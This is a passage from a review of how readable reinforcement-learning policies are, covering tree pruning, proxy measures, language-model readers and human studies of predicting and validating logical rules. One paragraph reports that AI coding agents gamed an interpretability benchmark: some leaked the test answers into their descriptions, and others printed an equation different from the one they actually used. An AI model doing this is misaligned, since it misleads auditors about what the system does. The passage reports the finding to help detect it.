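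Izza and colleagues found the same problem in trees learned from real data. They trained trees with two programs. Across the 30 datasets in their table, an average of 32% of paths were redundant with the program that searches for optimal trees, and 47% with the other. Removing the redundancy from a whole tree took well under a second on average. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same researchers proved that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have redundant paths, and they found such paths in trees that other researchers had published as examples.

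These results are for classifiers, but the method works on any tree that picks an action from a finite set. An auditor should run it before judging a tree by the length of its paths, because the paths may contain more than a reader needs to know.

The method treats every combination of answers as possible, so it can miss some simplifications. Suppose another policy turns only if there is a wall ahead and no lava ahead. The method keeps both tests because the agent would not turn if a wall and lava were both ahead. The grid never has both ahead at once, so "wall ahead" is enough. An auditor who knows such facts about the environment can add them to the check.

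### Running time and file size

We can't compare a tree with a neural network by counting rules or questions, because the two have different parts. Kohler and colleagues therefore used two measures meant to apply to any policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the work of tracing one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the work of reading all of it.

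The measures make sense only if every policy is in the same form. Software for neural networks does many multiplications at once, which a person can't do. Kohler and colleagues therefore *unfolded* each policy, rewriting it as plain Python with every operation written out and run in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same family took almost the same time to run, however many parameters they had.

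For example, a simple policy for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, unfolds to a few lines that calculate a score for each of three actions. Each score is a weighted sum of the car's position and velocity, plus a constant, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The numbers are:

| | Push left | Coast | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
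| Weight on position | 0.969 | −0.205 | −0.763 |
| Weight on velocity | −30.83 | 22.592 | 8.237 |
| Constant | 0.575 | −0.63 | 0.054 |

Their roughly 40,000 distilled policies came from four families:

- linear policies, like the one above
- decision trees that test one input at a time
- *oblique* trees, whose questions test a weighted sum of inputs
- small neural networks, with two layers of 2 to 16 units

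About 35,000 of these policies were for simple control tasks such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The Atari policies received object positions instead of screen pixels, so their inputs already had a meaning.

The families ranked differently on the two measures. Decision trees were faster than neural networks, because choosing an action means following only one path through the tree. But neural networks could be smaller in bytes than trees with a similar number of parameters. This is consistent with Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to understand than a huge tree.

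No family was best on every task. A neural network offered the best compromise between reward and either measure of readability on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. Of the task properties they examined, Kohler and colleagues found that the number of inputs best predicted how simple a task's good policies were, accounting for 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for size. An auditor should therefore be sceptical when a developer promises a readable policy for a task with hundreds of inputs.

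Some of these tasks count as "solved" at a modest level of performance. Kohler and colleagues lowered some of the thresholds, and for the HalfCheetah robot they required a return of 3,000, whereas good neural networks reach well over 8,000.

They also tested whether simpler policies are easier to verify. For each task, they generated 500 random questions of the form "is there a state in this region where the policy takes an action in that range?" and timed how long a solver took to prove that the answer was no. The time fell steeply as the networks got simpler. They timed only neural networks because trees require different software, which would have made the times hard to compare. The result supports keeping networks small but provides no evidence that trees or rule sets are quicker to verify than networks.

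Kohler and colleagues recruited no readers. They argue that their measures are valid because they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found that people understand trees more easily than equations and that model size matters. That is a weak test, since many other measures would also favour small models and trees. Inference time also understates how hard arithmetic is for most people, who find it harder to multiply two numbers than to compare them, while a processor does both about as easily.

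The Mountain Car policy is tiny and runs almost instantly, so it does well on both measures, yet few readers would see at a glance what it does. Some algebra shows that at position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the car pushes left if it is already rolling left faster than about 0.009, coasts if it is rolling right faster than about 0.067, and otherwise pushes right. This is roughly "push the way you are already going", a rule that is easy to understand but that readers have to work out for themselves.

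### Making a tree smaller

If a tree scores badly on these measures, an engineer can try to prune it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic pruned trees with up to 1,024 leaves, distilled from neural networks, and used the number of leaves as a proxy for readability.

One step shortens the tree without changing the action it chooses in any state. If both answers to a question lead to the same action, the program replaces the question with that action.

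Their most successful method goes further and changes the policy. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy and count how often it reaches each node of the tree.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller policy and measure its reward.
4. Keep the change if the reward has not fallen too far. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

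On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, the results for selected sizes were:

| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

A tree with 32 leaves fits on one page, unlike a tree with 1,024. The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the full tree's reward and did better than trees three or four times its size. The scores are noisy, with reported spreads of about 90 to 165 points, so small differences between rows mean little.

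The method is risky for a safety audit because rarely visited nodes often handle emergencies. Ringer and Tokic noticed that some of these nodes are crucial for reward, so they check the reward after each cut. But this check can detect only losses that affect the reward and occur during the test runs. A branch that brakes for a child on the road might go unused in a hundred test episodes, and the method would delete it. An auditor should ask for the list of deleted branches, which the method records, and review the states that each one covered. If the tree is a surrogate for a network that stays in use, pruning also removes exceptions that the network may still make.

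Ringer and Tokic didn't test whether people understand the smaller trees better. They acknowledge that a tree's content may matter more than its size, since people may find a larger tree easier to read if they understand what its tests refer to.

### Language models as readers

A language model can read a policy in seconds and answer questions about it, so several research groups have used one in place of a person. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) scores a program by how well a language model can rebuild it from a description. One model describes the program in everyday language, without going through it line by line. A second checks the description for programming jargon. A third writes a new program from the description alone. The score is how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's,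 taking the best of five attempts.

The restriction on line-by-line descriptions is essential because, without it, the first model could describe a neural network by listing its weights, and the third could rebuild the network perfectly even though nobody had understood it.

Bashir and colleagues tested whether the score falls when programs become harder to read. They first used ten ordinary programs, such as one that sorts a list, and ten deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, taken from a contest for confusing code. GPT-4 rebuilt all of the ordinary programs but none of the unreadable ones. The researchers then tested 20 policies for a strategy game and added lines that did not change the policies' behaviour. The last column shows how similar each policy was to another chosen at random from the same set.

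| | Original | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added | A different policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| Same match result | 84.0% | 70.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% |

With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt policy resembled the original no more than an unrelated policy did. The score responds to clutter, but Bashir and colleagues only assumed that clutter makes programs harder for people to understand too. They warn that a language model may know more about the game than the intended readers do, and they consider user studies the gold standard. The score also depends on the model. A newer model would probably be less affected by the clutter, although the programs would be no easier for people to read.

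Other researchers use language models more loosely. *Scheduling That Speaks* limited its programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard to understand, and had ChatGPT-4.1 explain one of its programs in words. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) extracted rules with weighted sums from neural policies. They measured readability mainly by the number of parameters, but also asked a language model to judge how explainable the rules were. Such a judgement is weaker evidence than a rebuilt program, because a model can rate a policy as clear without being able to describe what the policy does.

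The most extensive test from 2026 used models that predict a number from a table of data, not policies. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the printed form of each predictor and asked it questions from a set of 200. The questions covered what the predictor would output for a given input, which inputs mattered, and which input would produce a given output. The predictors came from synthetic data, so the language model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

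Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the tests and a small tree 66%, while a large neural network passed 17%. The language model did about as well with a short equation as with a small tree, which suggests that arithmetic is less of an obstacle for it than for people. In one example, it correctly predicted the output of a linear equation but failed to find the input that would produce a given output, although the equation contained all the necessary information. An auditor who wants to know when a policy takes a certain action must also work backward from output to input.

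Singh and colleagues also had AI coding agents design new predictors that would score well, which revealed two ways to cheat. Some predictors printed the answers to the test questions in their descriptions, so they scored well on questions the agents had seen but much worse on new ones. Others printed a simplified equation but used a more complicated one to make predictions. The simplified equation may be a fair summary, but an auditor who reads it won't know that the software uses a different one. To rule this out, the auditor can calculate a few hundred outputs from the printed equation and compare them with the software's actual outputs.

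Language models may also struggle with rules that look small. *Pando* (2026) trained language models to make decisions according to hidden decision trees and had AI agents try to recover the rules. It used trees no deeper than four questions because the agents' performance levelled off at about that depth. The agents had to infer the rules, which is harder than reading them, so they might be able to follow a deeper tree if it were printed out.

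*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can also give the right answer without using the explanation. It might guess from general knowledge that an agent turns away from lava. A fair test therefore needs a control without the explanation. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its plan for a benchmark. An AI coding agent will receive a faulty policy, such as a cooling controller whose thermometer reads 5°C too high, and try to repair it using an explanation such as a distilled tree. The score will be the repaired policy's reward. Repairing a policy is closer to auditing it than predicting its actions is, but the paper has no results yet.

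### How the proxies compare with people

The most direct check of a proxy comes from Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They counted the operations a computer performs to reach one decision, a measure close to the computing time in seconds that Kohler and colleagues later used. Each question in a tree adds three operations, so a path with five questions takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. They asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of small trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

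People took longer as the number of operations rose, both to work out a model's output and to say what it would be after a small change to the input. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for trees, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for the other two kinds of model, perhaps because the models covered a narrow range of sizes or because some people never understood the task.

Slack and colleagues also describe two earlier studies by Lage and others. In the first, 900 people answered questions about rule sets of varying complexity. More complex rules slowed them down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. The second used people's responses to choose between decision trees. The best proxy for readability was the number of nodes for some datasets and the average path length for others, so an auditor has no good reason to rely on a single measure.

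| Proxy | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Length of the shortest formula | Feldman found that it predicts how well people learn a rule from examples; reading was not part of the experiment |
| Operations per decision | Slack and colleagues found that it predicts time, and accuracy only for trees |
| Complexity of a rule set | Lage and others found that it predicts time but not accuracy |
| Running time and bytes after unfolding | Kohler and colleagues found rough agreement with older user studies but recruited nobody |
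| Number of leaves after pruning | Ringer and Tokic leave this to future user studies |
| Rebuilding from an explanation | Bashir and colleagues compared it with deliberate clutter, not with people |
| Questions answered by a language model | Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well this reflects human understanding |

The proxies are more useful for ruling policies out than for approving them. Slack and colleagues' participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which took more than 100 operations per decision. This limit is rough because it comes from arithmetic rather than logic, but some policies exceed it by so much that the difference hardly matters. Kresse and Lampert's standard robot controller looks up about 2,000 tables for every action, so an auditor can rule out tracing it by hand without running a user study. A tree with five questions per path is far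 below the limit and is worth testing with people who know what its predicates mean.

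## Testing whether people can predict the policy's actions

Researchers usually run a forward simulation test to find out whether people can follow a policy. A volunteer reads the printed policy and works out its action in several states, then does the same with another kind of policy, usually a neural network.

The researchers can record how many answers are correct, how long the volunteer takes to answer, and how readable the volunteer thinks the policy is. Accuracy means little unless it is compared with the score expected from guessing. If a policy has only two actions, a person who guesses will get half the answers right on average, and about one guesser in 32 will get a perfect score on a five-question test. Readability ratings are easy to collect but measure only opinions.

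A fair comparison needs two policies that do the same task about equally well, because engineers wouldn't consider a tree that crashes a spacecraft as an alternative to a network that lands it, even if the tree were easier to read. The policies should also be about as large as the ones engineers would deploy, because almost anyone can follow a tree with two questions. Finally, the network should be small enough that a person could plausibly work through it, and it should be printed in its most readable form. If the network has 70,000 weights, a better result for the tree shows only that people can't do that many multiplications by hand.

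### Balancing a pole

Silva and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment with policies that balance a pole on a cart. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the policy pushes the cart left or right. Fifteen people answered an online questionnaire about a hardened decision tree, a hardened decision list and a simplified neural network. For each model, they predicted the action in five states and then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

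People rated both the tree and the list as significantly more readable and usable than the network (p < 0.0001 for each, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if people found the models equally readable). They also finished the five predictions significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network. The order of the models from fastest to slowest was very consistent across participants. Silva and colleagues' test statistic for time was 26, and the maximum for 15 people and three models is 30.

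Participants had to predict the policy's actions, but the study doesn't report how many of their predictions were correct. It therefore shows that people worked faster with the logical policies and preferred them, but not that they understood them better, since someone who misreads a policy can also finish quickly.

The choice of network complicates the result further. Silva and colleagues had tried networks of several sizes, and the one that balanced the pole best had no hidden layers. The version they considered for the study also left out the usual nonlinear functions. Without those, a network only computes a weighted sum of the four measurements for each action and picks the action with the higher sum. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a single formula with four weights and a constant. Qian and colleagues print a policy of this kind for the same task:

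0.508 + 0.892 × position + 5.57 × velocity + 38.7 × angle + 5.94 × angular velocity

The cart goes one way if the calculated result is above a cut-off and the other way if it is below. Silva and colleagues first showed participants a simplified network diagram, with the weights reduced to two possible values to make the calculation "much easier and less frustrating". When participants saw the full diagram afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

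Simplifying the network's arithmetic made its actions easier to predict, but it also produced a different policy, and the paper doesn't report whether that policy can balance a pole. Of the two logical policies, the hardened list balanced the pole less well than the hardened tree. The one-line formula would have been a fairer comparison. People might still have found it harder to predict than the logical policies because it involves multiplication, but the gap would probably have been smaller.

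### Driving with a tree or a network

A later study, *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), had more participants and measured accuracy. It tested trees that drive a simulated car. Like the trees of Hirota and colleagues, they come from straight-through training and have a small formula in each leaf. Here the formula computes the car's acceleration and lane change from a few inputs.

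The 34 participants worked with a tree, a written paragraph with the same rules, and a neural network. They calculated each model's two outputs for three inputs, which gave a score out of six for each model. Some participants had policies for a highway based on Interstate 94 in Michigan, and others for a circular road with several lanes.

People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The paper describes the difference in time as "quicker to validate", but participants only calculated outputs and did not judge whether the driving was acceptable. The results were similar on both roads. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any measure, which suggests that people benefited from the rules and not from the diagram.

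The results did not support two other expectations. Participants did not get better with practice, and were most accurate and fastest on the first input. They may have been tired by the later ones, or the first may have been easier because there were fewer cars on the road. Adding a picture of the traffic didn't help significantly either. That makes sense for this task, because a person can calculate a formula's output without knowing that one of the numbers is the distance to the next car.

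The paper does not give the size of the network in the study, so it is hard to judge how fair the comparison was. The table shows some of the policies the researchers trained. The ring road figures come from an earlier paper on the same trees, *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022).

| Road | Policy | Parameters | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Tree with 4 leaves | 49 | 911 |
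| Highway | Small network | 46 | 907 |
| Highway | Large network | 71,426 | 897 |
| Ring road | Tree with 16 leaves | 205 | 1,280 |
| Ring road | Small network | 221 | 646 |
| Ring road | Medium network | 3,266 | 1,240 |

On the highway, a tree and a network of about the same size earned about the same return, which makes them a nearly ideal comparison. However, the network made 13 unsafe lane changes in ten test episodes, while the tree made none. On the ring road, researchers have to choose between matching size and matching performance, because the small network drives badly and the network that drives well has about 16 times as many parameters as the tree.

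A tree also takes less work to follow than a network of equal size. In a balanced tree with four leaves, a reader answers two questions and uses the formulas in one leaf, while the network's output can depend on all 46 of its numbers. Following only one path helps with local simulatability but not with understanding the whole policy.

### Explanations for a teammate

People sometimes have to predict a policy's actions while doing something else. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied this in the building game Minecraft. A person and a computer-controlled teammate had to make a house from 89 objects. The teammate gathered materials and crafted some of the parts, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote two small decision trees by hand to control the teammate, each with four leaves. One inferred what the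 person was doing, and the other used this to choose the teammate's next action.

In a first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games with no explanation, with a short phrase giving the teammate's current decision, or with the full trees and the active path highlighted. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them with three kinds of questions. The first kind was about the current situation, and the second was about how the teammate made decisions. The third was about what the teammate would do next, what it would do if the inputs changed, and which inputs would make it take a helpful action.

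The explanations made no significant difference on the questions about the current situation, which people could answer from the video. Both the phrase and the trees helped people understand how the teammate made decisions. On the third group of questions, people did significantly better with the trees than with no explanation. This result is some of the best evidence that a tree helps people predict behaviour. One of those questions required people to work backwards from an action to its conditions, as an auditor often must.

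In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, once under each condition. The teammate ran the same program each time, although the researchers told participants that they would play with three different programs. Everyone had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. The researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how fast they built a house alone.

| | Short phrase | Full decision tree |
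|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster than with no explanation | No benefit, and slower than with the phrase |
| Experts | Slower with explanations than without | Slower with explanations than without |

The result for experts pools both kinds of explanation. Experts also built faster when the display covered only how the teammate chose its actions than when it also covered what the teammate inferred the person was doing. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a helpful teammate would do, so reading about it took them more time than it saved.

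The split between novices and experts is tentative, because the groups were small and the researchers formed them after noticing two clusters in the building times. An auditor also has more time than someone in the middle of a game. But the experiment shows that people can answer questions about a tree correctly and still not benefit from it. An operator who has to supervise a machine in real time may be better off with a short status message, even if an auditor needs the full tree.

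Participants rated the teammate with the tree as more intelligent than the one without an explanation, although both ran the same program and the tree didn't make anyone faster. Their ratings alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also found a mismatch between opinions and performance, in a study of 20 participants. A new kind of summary helped them answer questions about how several agents coordinated, compared with flowchart-like graphs of each agent's policy, but they showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because flowcharts were familiar. These results make studies that rely mainly on ratings less convincing.

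### Predicting without the policy on the page

People can trace a printed tree by reading it carefully, without necessarily understanding it. A harder test is to show people explanations of some of an agent's decisions, take the explanations away, and ask them what the agent will do in a new situation. The second experiment in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* used this test with 90 people and three scenarios built with StarCraft II.

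Participants watched videos of an agent and could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then watched four new videos and chose the agent's next action from three options, or answered "I don't know". In the collaborative scenario, they chose their own next action to help the agent. The best explanations combined conditions from a small surrogate tree with the agent's goals and a later action that the current action would enable.

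| Scenario | Correct with no explanation | Correct with the best explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an enemy base | 38% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 81% |

All three improvements were statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show how much the tree contributed, because participants received it only as part of a longer explanation. It does show that even people given good explanations can mispredict the next action 20% to 40% of the time. An auditor should therefore keep the rules at hand rather than rely on memory to predict what a policy will do.

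Two 2025 papers also test explanations in words. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, participants read explanations of two simulated rescue agents, judged whether the explanations were reasonable and helpful, and predicted the agents' next moves. In *From Actions to Words*, participants matched written summaries to videos of a goal-directed, a short-sighted or a random agent. These tasks can show whether a description conveys what an agent is like, but they don't test whether a person can read the policy itself. A summary could let people tell a goal-directed agent from a random one and still leave out a dangerous exception.

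### A tree with unnamed features

Qian and colleagues ran a larger human study than the one with the pole, but it shows less. They gave 50 people a decision tree distilled from a network that plays MsPacman, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The participants worked out the tree's action in four states, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues credit the protocol to Kohler and colleagues, who recruited no participants themselves.

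The tree's predicates are thresholds on 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the game's images. The first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Someone who had never heard of the game could therefore predict the tree's actions as well as an expert. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning and hope to replace them with meaningful ones.

The published questions also don't seem to match the published tree. Each question gives values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree checks feature 13 first. Participants couldn't have done that check unless the instructions told them to treat missing features as zero. Most of the values are also in the thousands, such as 6,909.615 for feature 2, while the three thresholds in the paper's worked example are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08.

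The paper's Appendix H charts the answers, response times and trust ratings, but its text gives no overall accuracy or average time. The main problem is that participants saw only one model. High accuracy would show that people can follow this tree, but not that trees are easier to follow than other models. If 90% of their answers were correct, for example, they might still have scored 95% with a list of rules, or the same 90% with the logistic regression that the researchers had distilled from the same network. Qian and colleagues list a comparison of several kinds of model as future work.

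### Tables, trees and lists of rules

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have compared ways of writing logic. Their experiments use classifiers or invented rules, which makes it easier to change one feature of the format at a time.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared models for credit scoring, using inexperienced readers. People preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the other forms. A decision table puts each condition in its own column and each case in its own row. The lava policy needs four rows, where a dash means that the answer doesn't matter:

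| Lava ahead | Wall ahead | Left empty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | – | – | TURN |
| no | yes | yes | TURN |
| no | yes | no | FORWARD |
| no | no | – | FORWARD |

The table's rows correspond to the four leaves of the tree, so both contain the same logic. The table may be easier to scan because each condition stays in the same column. It also has a separate row for the case in which the agent walks into a wall.

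The best format may depend on the task. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games, and an experiment in which people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately with unordered rules than with an ordered list. An auditor can often convert a small policy between formats automatically, so it makes sense to try more than one.

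Lage and colleagues then studied what makes a set of rules hard to use. They hand-wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation from the rules, check whether a given recommendation was consistent with them, or say whether changing one observation would change the answer. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules defined.

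A defined concept is a name for a combination of conditions. In the lava policy, a designer could define "cornering" as "wall ahead and left square empty" and then write "TURN if lava ahead or cornering". *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the first paper from the project, found that people answered faster when the rules spelled out the conditions instead of using such names, by about 15 seconds in one domain and 12 seconds in the other. Each additional concept added about 8 and 5 seconds respectively. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time.

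Extra rules slowed people down the most. Repeating a condition had a smaller effect, and accuracy hardly changed. The 2019 paper confirms that new concepts matter more than repeated conditions across all three tasks and both domains.

This complicates the advice to make policies readable by inventing higher-level predicates. A new name shortens the rules, but a reader has to look up what it means. Participants had little chance to learn the names, because each question was about a different alien. An auditor who spends a week with one policy might learn a term like "cornering" once and then save time on every rule that uses it. Familiar concepts may help sooner. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which intermediate predicates that people recognised sometimes helped them work out a program's output faster.

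### From tracing a decision to finding a fault

These experiments support giving people a small tree or rule set when they need to reconstruct one decision, such as why a car changed lanes before an accident. An investigator already has the state from the car's records and only has to follow the path. The evidence is strongest for policies with a few questions, and no study here establishes an advantage over a compact network that performs equally well and is shown in its simplest form.

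The experimenter chose the state in nearly all the tracing questions. An auditor looking for unknown faults has to think of the state first and then judge whether the action is acceptable, and testing that judgement requires a different experiment.

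## Testing whether people can spot unsafe behaviour in logical rules

*Validation* means judging whether everything the rules allow is acceptable. It is harder than predicting an action because the reader has to consider every situation, and the rules may still allow something unacceptable even if every example checked so far was fine.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran two experiments on how well people can spot unsafe behaviour in logical rules. Participants read rules about a robot's route through a simple game and had to decide whether the robot would always win.

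### Rules about whole plans

Both experiments used *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for stating how measurements may change over time. Its predicates are comparisons such as y ≤ 2. STL combines these with AND, OR and NOT, as a rule set does, and adds operators for time. G[a,b] ("globally") means that something holds at every moment from a to b. F[a,b] ("finally") means that it holds at least once in that period.

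A *specification* is a formula that a system must obey. Whereas a policy chooses actions, a specification defines which whole plans are permitted, and planning software may then pick any of them.

As an invented example, a robot starts at column 0, row 0 of a grid and has 30 steps to reach a goal at column 4, row 0. A guard stands still at column 2, row 3, and catches the robot if it comes within one square. With x for the column and y for the row, the specification is

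F[0,30](x = 4 ∧ y = 0) ∧ G[0,30](y ≤ 2)

In English, the robot must be at the goal at least once in the 30 steps and must never go above row 2. Driving straight along row 0 obeys the specification and wins. But the robot can also obey the specification by climbing to row 2, passing right next to the guard and coming back down to the goal, and on that route the guard catches it. The specification is therefore invalid, although changing y ≤ 2 to y ≤ 1 would make it valid.

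A reader who finds the straight route first may well stop looking. If the robot can stay put or move in four directions at each step, there are 5³⁰ sequences of moves, or about 9 × 10²⁰. That is too many to trace one by one, so the reader has to reason about groups of plans at once.

Formulas in research papers are often harder to judge. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), the paper on the first experiment, quotes an example from another group's work and calls it simple. The formula requires that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y is at least 3.31 from 473 to 490, and that otherwise y drops below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Even with this exact English translation, nobody can tell whether the behaviour is safe without knowing what is moving and where the hazards are.

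### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers and from research groups in *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The participants learned the game and the notation, and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and earned a flat fee plus 67 cents for each correct answer.

A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team's plans. To win, blue had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

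- valid, because every plan that obeys the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can obey the specification
- invalid, because some plan that obeys the specification loses

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give about 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every case without reading it would have scored about 50%, better than the average participant.

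The specifications came as raw formulas, English text with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented, or decision trees whose questions were STL conditions. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. Unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the low scores, because the text had none.

The length and nesting of a specification made no significant difference either, but the specifications ranged only from 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were no more than a paragraph of text, far shorter than those in any real system.

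Participants were right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong significantly more often than right when it allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and approved the specification once they had found it. In the example with the guard, this would mean finding the straight route and looking no further. In a safety audit, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the auditor approves a dangerous system.

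People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation between familiarity and score was weak (0.28). Scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5. These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. An auditor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that a specification is safe.

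Siu and colleagues also checked what evidence other researchers had for calling temporal logic interpretable. They searched one database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited social-science research to support their approach, but none built the findings of that research into their algorithms. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

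Some earlier studies tested how well people with training read formal specifications. Siu and colleagues describe one by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer of students in a course on Z, another specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. These scores are much better than 45%, but they fell as the questions required more reasoning, and none of the questions was about whether a whole system was safe.

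### Drawing plans before deciding

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested this in a second experiment, in *STL* (2024). The 55 participants, again mostly without training in formal methods, each judged ten specifications for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. They could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

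One group only had to say whether a specification was valid. The other two first had to draw routes on the map. They needed three routes that satisfied the specification and won to call it valid, or one that satisfied it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
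| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without checks | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with checks | 67% | 40 minutes |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although drawing roughly doubled the time taken. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With about 15 people per group in the analysis and scores this variable, the experiment could reliably detect only a gain of roughly 15 points or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

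The improvement from 45% to 65% is also smaller than it looks, because guessing would score 33% in the first experiment, which had three possible answers, and 50% in the later one, which had two. Participants covered about 18% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score in the first experiment and about 30% in the later one. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight people who had evidently given up, some of whom had spent less than a minute on each question.

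In the group without checks, 34% of the routes broke the specification, even though the instructions required people to obey it and this was always possible. Some routes were off by one step, while in others people ignored whole conditions.

People who drew routes that obeyed a specification didn't always judge it correctly. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn such routes than people who rightly rejected it. Those who approved it had understood the rules well enough to find safe routes, but missed the dangerous ones. Some of those who rejected it did so because of a losing route that the specification forbade.

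Participants were about as accurate on invalid specifications as on valid ones, so this experiment did not clearly reproduce the bias towards approval. One possible reason is that approving took more work than rejecting in two of the three groups, where it required three routes instead of one. The bias is a serious risk for auditors, but it has not been established as a general pattern in how people read rules.

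One participant later described a promising way to search for failures: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. In the guard example, a reader using this approach would check row 2 first. Hurley and colleagues don't report whether the approach improved the participant's score.

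### Misreading the operators

Some errors start with a misunderstanding of what the formula means, before the reader considers any plans. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied such misconceptions in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), which looks at linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that counts steps instead of measuring time. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

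After a first round of surveys to collect likely misconceptions, researchers tested three groups of people who had all studied or used linear temporal logic (LTL). Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

| Group | Wrong when translating into English | Wrong when translating into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
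| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reading formulas was easier than writing them, but even researchers misread about one formula in seven. People often misunderstood the operator "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 thought the red light could stay on forever.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". A formula without a time operator applies only to the first moment, so "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" doesn't cover a pedestrian who appears a second later. Some people also assumed an "always" that wasn't there when reading formulas. An auditor who did this could approve a rule that protects pedestrians only at the moment the car starts.

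Greenman and colleagues also asked whether a particular sequence of states obeyed a formula, which is closer to prediction than to validation. People did better at this. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that participants were right significantly more often than wrong in every case but one, which involved sequences that broke the formula. This gives some support to the idea that people find violations harder to recognise.

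### Noticing a model's mistakes

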